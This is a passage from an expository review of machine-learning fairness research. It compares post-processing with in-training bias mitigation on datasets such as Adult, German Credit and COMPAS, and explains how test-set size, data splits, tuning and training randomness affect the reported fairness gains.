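minimize the error rate, subject to |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| ≤ r and |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| ≤ r

Here r is the largest equalized odds difference the researcher will accept. Popular software handled only the strict case, r = 0, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that also handles looser limits. Unprocessing is the same search with no limit, in which a researcher takes a model trained to be fair and picks the cut-offs that make it most accurate, regardless of disparity.

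In the table, unprocessing raises the new method's accuracy from 77.0 to 77.9 percent and widens its gap to 0.125. The researcher can now compare it directly with the ordinary trees, which are 78.4 percent accurate, because neither model is under a fairness constraint. The trees have slightly better scores, so they are the more promising model to post-process.

Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model. Such models tend to be calibrated within each group, which means that about 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 do repay. Cruz and Hardt prove that with calibrated scores, the best cut-off is the same for every group:

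cut-off = cost of a wrong approval / (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong refusal)

If both mistakes cost the same, this is 0.5. For a lender that needs seven good loans to cover one default, it is 7/8.

### The test on 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used race as the protected attribute in the five Folktables tasks, which have 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. They ran two versions of each task, one with the four largest racial groups and one with only White and Black people. This gave ten scenarios, and MEPS, with 49,075 rows from three survey panels, was the eleventh.

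They started with four ordinary models: gradient boosting, a random forest, a neural network and logistic regression. They combined these with five mitigation methods wherever the software allowed:

- LFR and the correlation remover, which change the training data
- Agarwal and colleagues' method and a simpler grid-search version of it
- FairGBM, a form of gradient boosting with fairness constraints

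This gave 20 combinations, including the four ordinary models on their own. Cruz and Hardt trained each combination with 50 random settings, for a total of 1,000 models per scenario.

They then unprocessed all 1,000 models on a validation set (a fifth of the rows in the Folktables tasks) and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They post-processed that model on the same validation rows for every limit r, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test rows.

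In all 11 scenarios, the post-processed versions of that one model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within the margins of error. LFR could reach low disparity only with a large loss of accuracy. FairGBM and Agarwal and colleagues' method came closest to post-processing, but Agarwal's method took roughly ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

Hardt helped invent this form of post-processing and so had a stake in the result, but Cruz was the lead author of FairGBM, one of the methods that post-processing matched or beat.

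Some scenarios test mitigation better than others. With only two racial groups, the most accurate models for employment and changes of address had equalized odds differences below 0.01 before any post-processing, so there was almost no disparity to remove. The income task was a harder test, with a starting difference of 0.38 for four groups and 0.16 for two.

Cruz and Hardt advise researchers to take the best unconstrained model and adjust its cut-offs, which is slightly simpler than what they did. In three of the five main tasks, the most accurate model came from a mitigation method (the correlation remover for commuting and employment, and grid search for changes of address). Cruz and Hardt argue that these methods must have helped by producing more accurate scores, since unprocessing would otherwise have revealed a weaker model. But someone who trained only unconstrained models would not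 have had those scores to post-process.

The result is also less certain for small datasets. The margins of error on MEPS were wide, and Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that scores from smaller datasets may be too inaccurate for post-processing to work as well. They left out COMPAS and German Credit because of problems with those data, so their experiment doesn't directly test many of the gains in the literature, including those on the small German Credit dataset.

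### When post-processing should work

The strong results for post-processing have a basis in theory. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to each person's true probability of a positive outcome, given the recorded attributes, then post-processing is close to the best possible way to equalize error rates. Gradient boosting on large tables probably produces scores accurate enough for this result to apply.

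Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case where post-processing fails. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all people have a positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome 95 percent of the time, another attribute matches it 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The most accurate decision follows group membership when the two disagree, so a classifier that outputs only yes or no would assign yes to everyone in one group and no to everyone in the other. Post-processing those outputs could equalize error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a yes, although the second attribute alone would give equal error rates and 90 percent accuracy.

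Access to the scores solves the problem in this example. In the favoured group, people would score about 0.99 or 0.68 depending on the second attribute, and in the other group 0.32 or 0.01. A cut-off of 0.8 in the favoured group and 0.2 in the other would separate people by the second attribute and recover the 90 percent. The equalized odds processor adjusts decisions rather than scores, which may partly explain why it did so badly in Kozodoi and colleagues' credit comparison. Woodworth and colleagues also show that post-processing can fall short even with scores if the model type is too limited, such as a linear model for a nonlinear relationship.

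### Ordinary tree ensembles

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of mitigation method. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model, in more than 340,000 configurations, on eight datasets, including Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and two census tasks. The 17 included four ordinary tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, and three fairness methods, one from each family. They also included robust methods, which train neural networks to do well on the groups or cases where they would otherwise do worst.

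Gardner and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by two protected attributes, usually race and sex. They mainly measured overall accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group (worst-group accuracy) and the gap in accuracy between groups. The tree ensembles matched or beat the fairness and robust methods on all three measures. Another method had higher worst-group accuracy than the tree ensembles on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant.

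These measures differ from the ones in most mitigation papers. In the loan example, the ordinary boosted trees correctly classify 80 percent of group A and 76 percent of group B. Post-processing to exact equality lowers A's accuracy to 75 percent and leaves B's at 76. This reduces the equalized odds difference from 0.125 to zero, but it also lowers worst-group accuracy from 76 to 75 percent. Gardner and colleagues' finding that ordinary trees are hard to beat on worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the trees produce equal approval rates or error rates across groups.

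The fairness methods in the study used gradient boosting as their base, but the robust methods used neural networks, which often do worse than tree-based models on tabular data. Gardner and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the networks or the robust training limited the robust methods' performance.

Gardner and colleagues' review of earlier work supports the concern about weak baselines. Some researchers compared new methods with a single fixed baseline or tuned their models by hand. Ding and colleagues, for instance, did not tune the gradient boosting models to which they applied mitigation. Gardner and colleagues tuned the base model and the mitigation method together.

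### Apparent winners

Tuning can also decide which mitigation method looks best. In 2023, Han and colleagues published a benchmark of methods that change how a model is trained, using one group of settings for each dataset. They concluded that HSIC, which penalizes any statistical link between predictions and group membership, offered the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, reused the benchmark's code to test seven methods on seven tabular datasets. For each dataset they tried seven combinations of batch size (the number of rows the network processes at once), learning rate and network size. They also varied the random seed and used three strengths of each fairness penalty.

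On Adult, the best method depended on the training settings. HSIC did best with the benchmark's settings. With other settings, the prejudice remover and DiffDP, which penalizes the demographic parity difference directly, did equally well or better. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that usually led failed to learn at all, while adversarial debiasing gave good fairness scores.

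The ranking of methods also changed between datasets. HSIC did less well on COMPAS and German Credit, and Ganesh and colleagues suggest that small batches were the reason. HSIC estimates the link between predictions and groups by comparing pairs of people within a batch, and batches held 32 people for these small datasets, compared with 1,024 for Adult. The average results had hidden this weakness because most of the datasets were large.

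When Ganesh and colleagues kept only each method's best runs, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were on German Credit. This is partly expected, because German Credit is too small to reveal modest differences, and picking the best of many runs favours methods whose results vary a lot. The study covered only neural networks and did not include post-processing, so it can't confirm Cruz and Hardt's result. But it suggests that a small lead over another method at one setting is poor evidence that a method is better.

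When several methods tie, Ganesh and colleagues recommend choosing on other grounds, such as training time. On the census income task, DiffDP took 7 minutes 10 seconds to train, the same as an unmitigated network, while HSIC took 9 minutes 50 seconds.

### Objections to post-processing as the reference method

Post-processing usually needs group information that US lenders generally may not use in their decisions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bars creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", except where the law allows it. Separate cut-offs for men and women would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

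This changes which methods can fairly be compared. In the loan example, a lender barred from using the group when making decisions could not use the post-processed trees, which reached 77.8 percent. If the new method used the group only during training, its 77.0 percent at a gap of 0.05 could be the best legal option. Cruz and Hardt's finding about what the scores make possible would still hold, but the lender could not act on it.

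Some post-processing methods estimate each person's group instead of requiring it to be recorded. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), each person's cut-off depends on the probability that they belong to each group, given their other attributes. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) gives one algorithm that works with or without the recorded group. The right correction is harder to find when the group isn't recorded, because a larger correction no longer reliably reduces the disparity.

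Estimated groups may not satisfy US credit law either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended its rule in April 2026 to state that the law does not recognize liability for disparate impact, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The amendment also stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes. But the official commentary, quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies if someone designs them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristics. That wording could cover a cut-off that depends on a person's estimated race, and perhaps some methods that use race only in training.

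A second objection is that post-processing may decide some cases at random. In the last row of the loan table, the lender approves 280 creditworthy and 30 other members of group A. If a single cut-off could approve 300 creditworthy members of A with the same 30 mistakes, matching B's lower rate would mean replacing some good decisions with random ones. Narla's results changed between identical runs until he fixed the seed for the random step in Fairlearn, the open-source toolkit he used. Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable, but an applicant's result would still depend on chance.

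Cruz and Hardt show that a small tolerance can remove the need for random decisions. In one of their examples, a tolerance of r = 0.05 was enough. Agarwal and colleagues' method also relies on random draws, so the objection to random decisions applies to some of the alternatives too.

The effect of differences in tuning budgets is harder to determine. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 random settings for every combination, but a complicated method may need more to reach its best results. *Where to Intervene?* found that, on artificial data designed to protect privacy, methods that change the training corrected disparity less than the other two families, but notes that tuning for each task might change this.

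Giving each method the same computing budget would favour simple models even more than giving each the same number of tries. Gardner and colleagues trained about 12,000 versions of XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, on their largest dataset in one day on an ordinary processor. One of the robust methods needed 58 days on a graphics processor to train 3,250 versions. XGBoost therefore took about 7 seconds per model and the robust method about 26 minutes, although the hardware differed.

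### Later tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 partly supports post-processing. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents a method that corrects an existing model's predictions. On Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, the method achieved almost the same trade-off between fairness and accuracy as adversarial debiasing. This extends the evidence to two datasets that Cruz and Hardt did not use, but the comparison includes only one competing method.

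Combining fairness training with post-processing seems to add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested the combination on census income data and ENEM, a dataset about a Brazilian school exam, by training a model with a fairness method until its disparity fell below a set level and then post-processing it. The results generally fell between those of the two methods on their own, with slight improvements in some cases.

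Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026) challenge post-processing most directly, calling it "in general suboptimal" in *OT-FairBoost*. Their method adds a penalty to gradient boosting that grows with the distance between the groups' score distributions. They compared it with two post-processing methods on the same type of boosted trees. In the two Tennessee tests, they tried 100 random settings per method. The table gives their combined score, which weights predictive performance at three quarters and the demographic parity difference at one quarter.

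| Task and protected attribute | OT-FairBoost | Better post-processing method |
|---|---|---|
| Income in Tennessee, sex | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 80.7 ± 0.7 |
| Income in Tennessee, ethnicity | 81.2 ± 0.6 | 79.0 ± 0.7 |
| Job advertisements, gender | 28.0 ± 0.2 | 27.9 ± 0.2 |

The first and last differences are small compared with the margins of error. In the first test, post-processing removed all of the disparity while OT-FairBoost left 1.4 percentage points, so the two methods met different constraints. The result for ethnicity is more convincing because OT-FairBoost predicted better and left a smaller disparity, 4.2 points compared with 7.8.

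Even that result doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt, who studied equalized odds, not demographic parity. Shilova and colleagues ran one test on equalized odds, and their method cut the difference from 22.7 to 3.1 points with no loss of predictive performance. They compared it with three other methods that change how the model is trained, but not with post-processing.

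## How the split into training and test data changes the result

A random split determines which people's data train the model and which people's data test it. A different split changes both the model and the test, and therefore the reported gain. On the smaller datasets, changing only the people in the test set can shift a fairness measure by more than many published gains.

### Sampling error in a gap between groups

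The equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, so it depends only on people with a positive label. Suppose a model would approve a share p of all the creditworthy people in a group, and the test set happens to contain n of them. The number it approves varies like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin, and the measured rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The two groups consist of different people, so their chance errors are independent and the variances add up:

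standard error of the gap = √[p(A)(1 − p(A))/n(A) + p(B)(1 − p(B))/n(B)]

In German Credit, 110 of the 190 borrowers aged 25 or under repaid, as did 590 of the 810 older borrowers. A 30 percent test set therefore holds about 33 creditworthy younger borrowers and 177 older ones. If the true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups, the standard error of the measured difference between them is √(0.16/33 + 0.16/177) = 0.076, and the 95 percent interval is about ±0.15. The 33 younger borrowers account for 84 percent of the variance, so adding older borrowers would barely narrow the interval.

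The table repeats the calculation for 30 percent test sets from four datasets, using the public files and a true positive rate of 0.8 throughout. A rate closer to 0.5 would raise the standard errors by up to a quarter.

| Dataset and groups | People with a positive label in the test set | Standard error | 95% interval | Average absolute gap if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart disease, sex | 7 or 8 women, 34 men | 0.16 | ±0.32 | 0.13 |
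| German Credit, age | 33 younger, 177 older | 0.076 | ±0.15 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS, race | 247 white, 498 Black | 0.031 | ±0.06 | 0.025 |
| Adult, sex | 501 women, 2,862 men | 0.019 | ±0.04 | 0.015 |

The last column matters because most papers report the absolute gap, which cannot be negative. If the true gap is zero and the chance errors are roughly normal, the absolute gap averages about 0.8 (√(2/π)) times the standard error. On German Credit, a model that treated younger and older borrowers exactly alike would still show an absolute gap of 0.06 on average.

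Chance alone produces a higher equalized odds difference, because this metric takes the larger of two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. The same test set has only 24 younger and 66 older borrowers who did not repay. At a false positive rate of 0.5, the gap in that rate has a standard error of 0.12, and the equalized odds difference would average 0.11 even if both true gaps were zero.

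This floor can hide real gains. Suppose a baseline approves 70 percent of creditworthy younger borrowers and 83 percent of older ones, and a mitigation method brings both rates to 80 percent. The true gain is 0.13, but on test sets of this size the average absolute gap would fall from about 0.135 to 0.06, so the average reported gain would be only 0.07. Averaging over many splits corrects this only if the gaps keep their signs, so that chance errors in opposite directions cancel. Friedler and colleagues kept the sign in their difference measure for another reason, to see which group a model favoured.

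In *Robustness of Fairness*, Kamp, Zhao and Kutty isolated this kind of error by scoring fixed models on 800 test sets, each drawn with replacement from the same held-out people. For one logistic regression on the corrected German Credit data, with 400 people held out, the gap in true positive rate between age groups had a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 2.0 points. The formula above also gives 6.6 points for a test set of that size at a true positive rate of 0.8.

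On COMPAS, post-processing cut the average gap between Black and white defendants from 38.5 to 3.8 points in one of Kamp and colleagues' comparisons. The standard deviation of the gap also fell, from 4.5 to 2.8 points, but most of that fall probably comes from taking absolute values rather than from greater stability. If the true gap were zero and the chance errors were as large as before post-processing, the absolute gap would average 3.6 points with a standard deviation of 2.7. The remaining gap is therefore about what chance alone would produce.

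### Comparing two methods on the same people

Testing the baseline and the mitigated model on the same rows usually shows whether a method reduced the gap more precisely than these intervals suggest. If the test set happens to include unusually risky young borrowers, both models' true positive rates for that group fall, and subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes most of this shared error. Only people whose predictions differ between the two models contribute to the difference.

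In the example above, suppose the method approves an extra 10 percent of creditworthy younger borrowers and newly refuses 3 percent of older ones, with no other changes. The standard error of the gain is then √(0.10 × 0.90/33 + 0.03 × 0.97/177) = 0.054, compared with 0.114 if each model had a separate test set. Even with the smaller error, the 95 percent interval for the gain of 0.13 runs from about 0.02 to 0.24. One split of German Credit can therefore barely confirm that a method had any effect, even when it removed the whole gap.

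The advantage of a shared test set shrinks if the two models disagree about many people. A method that retrains the model might newly approve 20 percent of younger borrowers and newly refuse 10 percent, while newly approving 10 percent of older borrowers and newly refusing 13 percent. The true gain would still be 0.13, but its standard error would be 0.10, almost as large as with separate test sets. Post-processing that only moves a cut-off changes predictions in one direction within each group, which makes its effect easier to measure.

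### Ten splits on five datasets

Friedler and colleagues were among the first to show how much fairness results vary between splits, and wrote that earlier work did not appear to have mentioned it. They compared four fairness methods with four ordinary models on Adult, German Credit, two versions of COMPAS, and Ricci, which covers 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam. The fairness methods were the disparate impact remover, the prejudice remover, a limit on the covariance between group and prediction, and a pair of naive Bayes models, one for each group.

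Results for a single method varied widely across the benchmark's ten splits, and no method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. On Adult, the covariance limit seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and fairness by sex, but its disparate impact ratio had such a large standard deviation that Friedler and colleagues hesitated to recommend it. The variation grew when they applied the method to race and sex together, which divides people into smaller groups. They advised reporting results over a moderate number of random splits, including how stable those results are.

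Some of this variation is unavoidable. One third of the Ricci dataset gives a test set of about 39 people. The Adult test sets had about 10,000 people, but even there the disparate impact ratio becomes noisier as it approaches 1. If a model predicts a high income for 8 percent of women and 26 percent of men, the ratio is 0.31 and its standard error is about 0.02. If mitigation changes those rates to 16 and 20 percent, the ratio is 0.80 and its standard error is about 0.04. A method that brings the ratio closer to 1 can therefore look less stable than the baseline, even if its training is just as reliable.

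### Whether tuning removes the variation

Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), who introduced *FairPrep*, a software framework for fairness experiments, offered a different explanation. Friedler and colleagues had tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary models at their default settings, and a badly configured model may fit the data poorly and change a lot from one training set to the next. Schelter and colleagues also found that the earlier benchmark's code chose the fairness methods' settings by their results on the test rows, which a real user could not do because the outcomes would not yet be known.

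Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results exactly, because the code behind those results had not fixed the seeds for its splits, but they saw similar variation with default settings. They then ran 1,344 experiments on German Credit, using 16 seeds and the miscoded sex column. Each split assigned 70 percent of borrowers to training, 10 percent to validation and 20 percent to testing. The base models were logistic regression, with 12 possible settings, and decision trees, with 72. They combined tuned and untuned versions of these models with reweighing, the disparate impact remover and two methods that adjust predictions after training.

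In many cases the tuned model was more accurate and its fairness results varied less, most clearly with the disparate impact remover and reweighing. Schelter and colleagues concluded that the variation in earlier studies might result from the lack of tuning.

The experiment supports part of that conclusion. Tuning can reduce the variation that comes from unstable training, but not the variation that comes from a small test set. With 200 test rows, about 40 creditworthy borrowers fall in the group coded as women and 100 in the group coded as men. At a true positive rate of 0.8, the gap between the groups would vary between splits by about 0.07 even if the model never changed. Tuning could also lower the variation by making a model approve almost everyone, because a true positive rate of 0.95 varies much less than one of 0.8. The fairness results would then be steadier even though the model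 had not learned to treat the groups more alike.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because a standard deviation calculated from 16 runs is imprecise. Two independent sets of 16 runs can easily give standard deviations that differ by a factor of 1.5 by chance. Schelter and colleagues compared the spreads in charts, without a statistical test, and they compared the fairness of tuned and untuned models only on German Credit. Tuning might explain more of the variation on Adult, where test sets are large and sampling error is small, but this has not been tested. Their result supports tuning the baseline but gives little reason to trust a single split.

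### Why a constraint met in training can fail on test data

Some mitigation methods guarantee a small gap between groups on the training rows, but the guarantee is weaker for new people because the training rows are a sample. A training set of 700 German Credit borrowers has about 77 creditworthy people aged 25 or younger and 413 who are older. If the true positive rate is 0.8, the measured gap in that rate between the two groups has a standard error of 0.05. A researcher who adjusts the cut-offs until the measured gap is exactly zero also cancels the chance error in the training rows, which new borrowers will not share, so the true gap will typically be about 0.05 in one direction or the other. The gap measured on a test set of 300 also includes that set's sampling error, so its standard deviation is 0.09 and its absolute value would average 0.07.

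Flexible models such as Narla's random forests make this worse. If a model classifies nearly all its training rows correctly, both groups have a true positive rate close to 1 on those rows, so the method has nothing to correct.

In *Debiasing classifiers* (2020), Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues tested how often mitigation carries over to new people. They applied three methods to random forests on nine datasets, including Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and MEPS. The methods were reweighing, the equalized odds processor and a generalized version of the processor that can target other fairness measures. They divided each dataset into ten parts in ten different ways and used each part once for testing, which gave 100 training and test splits per dataset.

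On nearly every dataset, the results varied widely from split to split, and on many splits the model was less fair after mitigation than before. On Adult, MEPS, a loan dataset and a heart study, no method achieved equal treatment on test data. The uncertainty in the fairness measures was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy.

Two features of the design probably exaggerate the problem. Each test set was only a tenth of the data, or 100 people for German Credit, so results were bound to vary from split to split. And on six of the nine datasets, the fairness measure was one that ordinary reweighing and the equalized odds processor do not target. On Adult, for example, the measure compared how often predictions of high income were correct in each group. A method can achieve its own goal and still do badly on that measure, for the reasons given in the first section. Agrawal and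 colleagues acknowledge this for a related experiment, in which the equalized odds processor made Adult predictions less fair on the measure they used. They also left every model at its default settings, so the objection from *FairPrep* applies to their results too.

Their theory explains where the scatter comes from. They consider a model trained to minimize

λ × prediction error + (1 − λ) × disparity

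where λ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives more weight to fairness. On a sample of m people, this quantity differs from its true value by chance, and they derive the variance of the difference. For the demographic parity difference, the disparity term contributes

(1 − λ)² × [s(A)(1 − s(A))/n(A) + s(B)(1 − s(B))/n(B)]

where s is a group's approval rate and n is its number of members in the sample. The part in square brackets is the sampling variance from the start of this section, with approval rates in place of true positive rates. The smaller group dominates it, and halving that group's size doubles its contribution. In simulations with 20,000 people, Agrawal and colleagues confirmed that fairness results varied more as the protected group became rarer.

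The theorem describes only how noisy the objective is for one fixed model. Minimizing a noisier objective will plausibly lead to a more variable model, but the theorem does not prove this.

Agrawal and colleagues used the theory to suggest applying mitigation at less than full strength. For reweighing, this means moving each weight only part of the way from 1, so that a weight of 1.5 might become 1.25. Partial mitigation gave fairer results on test data than full mitigation in 12 of 27 combinations of method and dataset, so researchers would have to choose the strength for each dataset using validation data.

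### Balanced and random test sets

Several studies that prompted language models to make fair predictions from tables used test sets with equal numbers of people in every combination of group and label, rather than purely random ones. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* examined how much this choice affects the results by applying eight prompting methods to Adult with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It used test sets of 512 people, either balanced or drawn at random, and repeated each setting with three seeds.

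Averaged over the eight methods, the demographic parity difference was 138.4 percent higher on the random test sets, the equal opportunity difference was 49.7 percent higher, and the average odds difference was 36.2 percent higher. The averages for sex and race, calculated from each method's published results, are less uniform.

| Measure | Sex, balanced | Sex, random | Race, balanced | Race, random |
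|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0.065 | 0.150 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.162 |
| Average odds difference | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.107 |

The increase in the demographic parity difference is close to what the difference in base rates predicts. Balancing the test set gives both groups a base rate of 50 percent, while in the real data the base rates of men and women are more than 19 percentage points apart. As the first section showed, a difference in base rates adds that difference times (TPR − FPR) to the approval gap. For these methods, TPR − FPR averaged about 0.46 on the random test sets, so the real base rates should add about 0.09. The measured increase for sex was 0.085. A balanced test set, however large, therefore gives the wrong demographic parity difference for any real population with unequal base rates.

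Balancing should not change the other two measures on average, just as over-sampling defaulters does not change them in German Credit. It hardly changed them for sex. For race, the equal opportunity difference doubled, but a random sample of 512 people from Adult includes only about 12 high earners who are not white, compared with 128 in a balanced one. If the true positive rate were 0.65 in both groups, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 0.12 on the random test sets and 0.05 on the balanced ones. Much of the increase for race could therefore be sampling error.

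The researchers' significance tests are inconclusive. They pooled 27 results for each measure, from nine methods and three runs. But if the methods shared test sets, as the design suggests, the same dozen people could have shifted all nine results in a run together. The researchers recommend testing on realistic distributions, which is right for demographic parity. For a gap in true positive rates, a balanced test set gives a more precise estimate when test rows are limited, for example because every prediction costs money.

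### Standard errors for repeated splits

Repeating the split, as Friedler and colleagues advise, shows how much a result varies and gives a steadier average. The usual standard error of that average is s/√J, where s is the standard deviation of the results and J is the number of splits. This formula assumes that the results are independent, but with a 2:1 division any two training sets share many rows, and so do many pairs of test sets.

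Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out the effect of this overlap. If each result has variance v and any two results have a correlation of ρ, the mean of J results has variance

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

The first term does not shrink as J grows. The results also vary less among themselves than they would if they were independent, because an error they all share does not show up as a difference between them. On average, s² therefore estimates only v(1 − ρ). If ρ is roughly the share of rows used for testing, the two adjustments combine into a simple correction:

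corrected standard error = s × √(1/J + test rows/training rows)

With ten splits into training and test data at 2:1, the corrected formula multiplies the standard deviation by √(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.77 instead of the usual 0.32, so the standard error is about 2.4 times as large. Suppose a method's gain averages 0.05 over ten such splits, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of 0.05 ± 0.04, which suggests a real gain, but the corrected interval is 0.05 ± 0.11, which includes zero.

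Running more splits barely reduces the corrected standard error. In this example, going from ten splits to 100 lowers it only from 0.046 to 0.043, while the usual standard error falls from 0.019 to 0.006. A researcher who relied on the usual formula could therefore make almost any difference significant by running enough splits. Chen and colleagues used 50 splits at 70:30 in their 2022 comparison of 17 methods. If their test treated the runs as independent, it would have understated the standard errors by a factor of about 4.7, and some of the improvements and deteriorations they counted as significant may be specific to those datasets.

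The usual formula indicates how far the average might move if the researcher kept dividing the same 1,000 borrowers in new ways. The corrected formula estimates how far it might move with a new sample of borrowers, which matters more to anyone who wants to use the method. More splits cannot make up for having too few borrowers. Even if every borrower in German Credit served once as a test case for a fixed model, the gap in true positive rates between age groups would have a standard error of 0.042. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take about 17,000 test borrowers with the same mix of ages and outcomes.

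The correction is easy to apply. The machine learning toolkit Weka implements it in *PairedStatsCorrected*, which takes the ratio of test to training rows as an input. The correction's weakness is that it assumes a value for ρ, which is unknown in practice and depends on the method. The assumption works best for models that change little when some of their training rows change.

### A Bayesian comparison of two methods

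*Uncertainty Matters* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2024) introduces an approach that estimates this correlation separately for each method and group. The approach also replaces the yes-or-no result of a significance test with probabilities, such as the chance that one method is both fairer and more accurate than another.

For each group, the calculation first assumes that all combinations of the underlying rates of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives are equally likely. It then updates these probabilities using the group's test counts, draws a set of rates from the updated distribution, and simulates new counts from those rates. It computes accuracy and the fairness measures together from the simulated counts for all groups. After thousands of draws, the share in which method A beats method B is the estimated probability that it does so on a test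 set of that size.

Cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set, needs a correction because the results from different parts are correlated. With K parts, the method adds up the counts from all of them and divides the total by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation. If K is 10 and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 1,000 tested borrowers provide about as much information as 526 independent ones. To estimate ρ for a particular method, Barrainkua and colleagues repeatedly divide the data in half, run cross-validation on each half and compare the variation with that of a standard model.

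One study compared bias mitigation methods on German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, and repeated the comparison over 10,000 different ten-fold cross-validations to see how often each outcome occurred. It compared, for example, the disparate impact remover with a method that builds a fairness constraint into training, counting differences of up to 0.01 in accuracy or equal opportunity difference as ties. In 80 percent of the cross-validations, the disparate impact remover was more accurate and the constrained method was fairer. The constrained method was better overall in another 15 percent, and the disparate impact remover was better overall in 4 percent. A researcher who ran cross-validation only once, as most do, would have had about a one in five chance of reaching a different conclusion from the usual one.

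Barrainkua and colleagues then picked the most misleading of the 10,000 runs, in which the disparate impact remover appeared better overall. Given only that run, their approach assigned that conclusion a probability of 22 or 31 percent, depending on how they estimated ρ, and the usual outcome 64 or 56 percent. The approach did not recover the true frequencies, but it also did not assign a high probability to the misleading conclusion.

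Post-processing was less stable than the other methods tested. With the standard value of ρ, the region that should have contained 95 percent of the cross-validation results for a post-processed logistic regression contained only 90 percent. Estimating ρ specifically for this method roughly doubled the size of the region, which then contained 99 percent. This instability on a dataset of 1,000 people fits Cruz and Hardt's warning about post-processing on small datasets.

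All 10,000 cross-validations used the same 1,000 borrowers, so they measure how much a conclusion depends on how a researcher splits those borrowers, but not how often it would hold for other borrowers, whether from the same bank or another.

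## Randomness in training, and the claim that measured unfairness disappears

A model can change even if the people in the test set stay the same. A slightly different sample of past borrowers produces a slightly different model, and some programs produce different models from the same data. If a baseline looks unfair after one training run and fair after the next, a researcher who trains it only once may credit a mitigation method with reducing a disparity that another run would not have shown. Some researchers argue that most measured unfairness on the standard datasets disappears when they average over many models.

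### Three sources of variation

The measured gap between two groups depends on which people land in the test set, which people land in the training set, and chance events during training. A neural network starts from random weights and processes the rows in random order, for example, and a random forest picks random rows and columns for its trees. If the three sources act independently, their variances add up:

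variance of the measured gap = variance from the test sample + variance from the training sample + variance from the training run

Suppose their standard deviations are 5, 3 and 2 percentage points. The measured gap then has a standard deviation of √(25 + 9 + 4) = 6.2 points. Averaging ten runs with different seeds on one split would reduce only the seed variance, from 4 to 0.4, and the standard deviation would still be 5.9 points. Which source of variation an experiment reveals depends on what the researcher changes between runs.

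| What changes | What stays fixed | What causes the spread in results |
|---|---|---|
| Test rows | Trained model | Test sample |
| Training rows | Test rows, training seed | Training sample |
| Training seed | Split | Training run |
| Nothing | Data, split, seed | Software and hardware |
| Split and training seed together | Dataset | All of the above, mixed |

Papers often use the same seed to control both the data split and the randomness in training. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) does this with five seeds on two small time-to-event datasets. A stronger fairness penalty consistently improved the average fairness score, while predictive performance varied more. This design tests whether a gain persists when the split and the training both vary, but it cannot separate their effects.

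Other papers report an interval that accounts only for variation in the test sample. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, compared six training runs that differed only in their seed. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the interval from resampling one run's test cases.

Some methods for tabular data also vary a lot between seeds. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) generates synthetic rows, and its two fairness ratios had standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.24, compared with about 0.005 to 0.07 for published alternatives. The paper averages three seeds, which leaves a standard error of 0.06 to 0.14, larger than many of the gains in this literature.

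### Different models from identical runs

Fixing the seed does not always make a training run repeatable. Graphics processors add up many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. Because computers round each intermediate sum, the order affects the last digits. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the program adds first. Over many training steps, such differences can grow enough to produce a noticeably different network.

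Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, measured how randomness in training affects fairness. They trained 22 mitigation methods and five baselines 16 times each, using the same data, split, seed, starting weights and data order every time. For one method, the demographic parity difference ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percent across the 16 runs.

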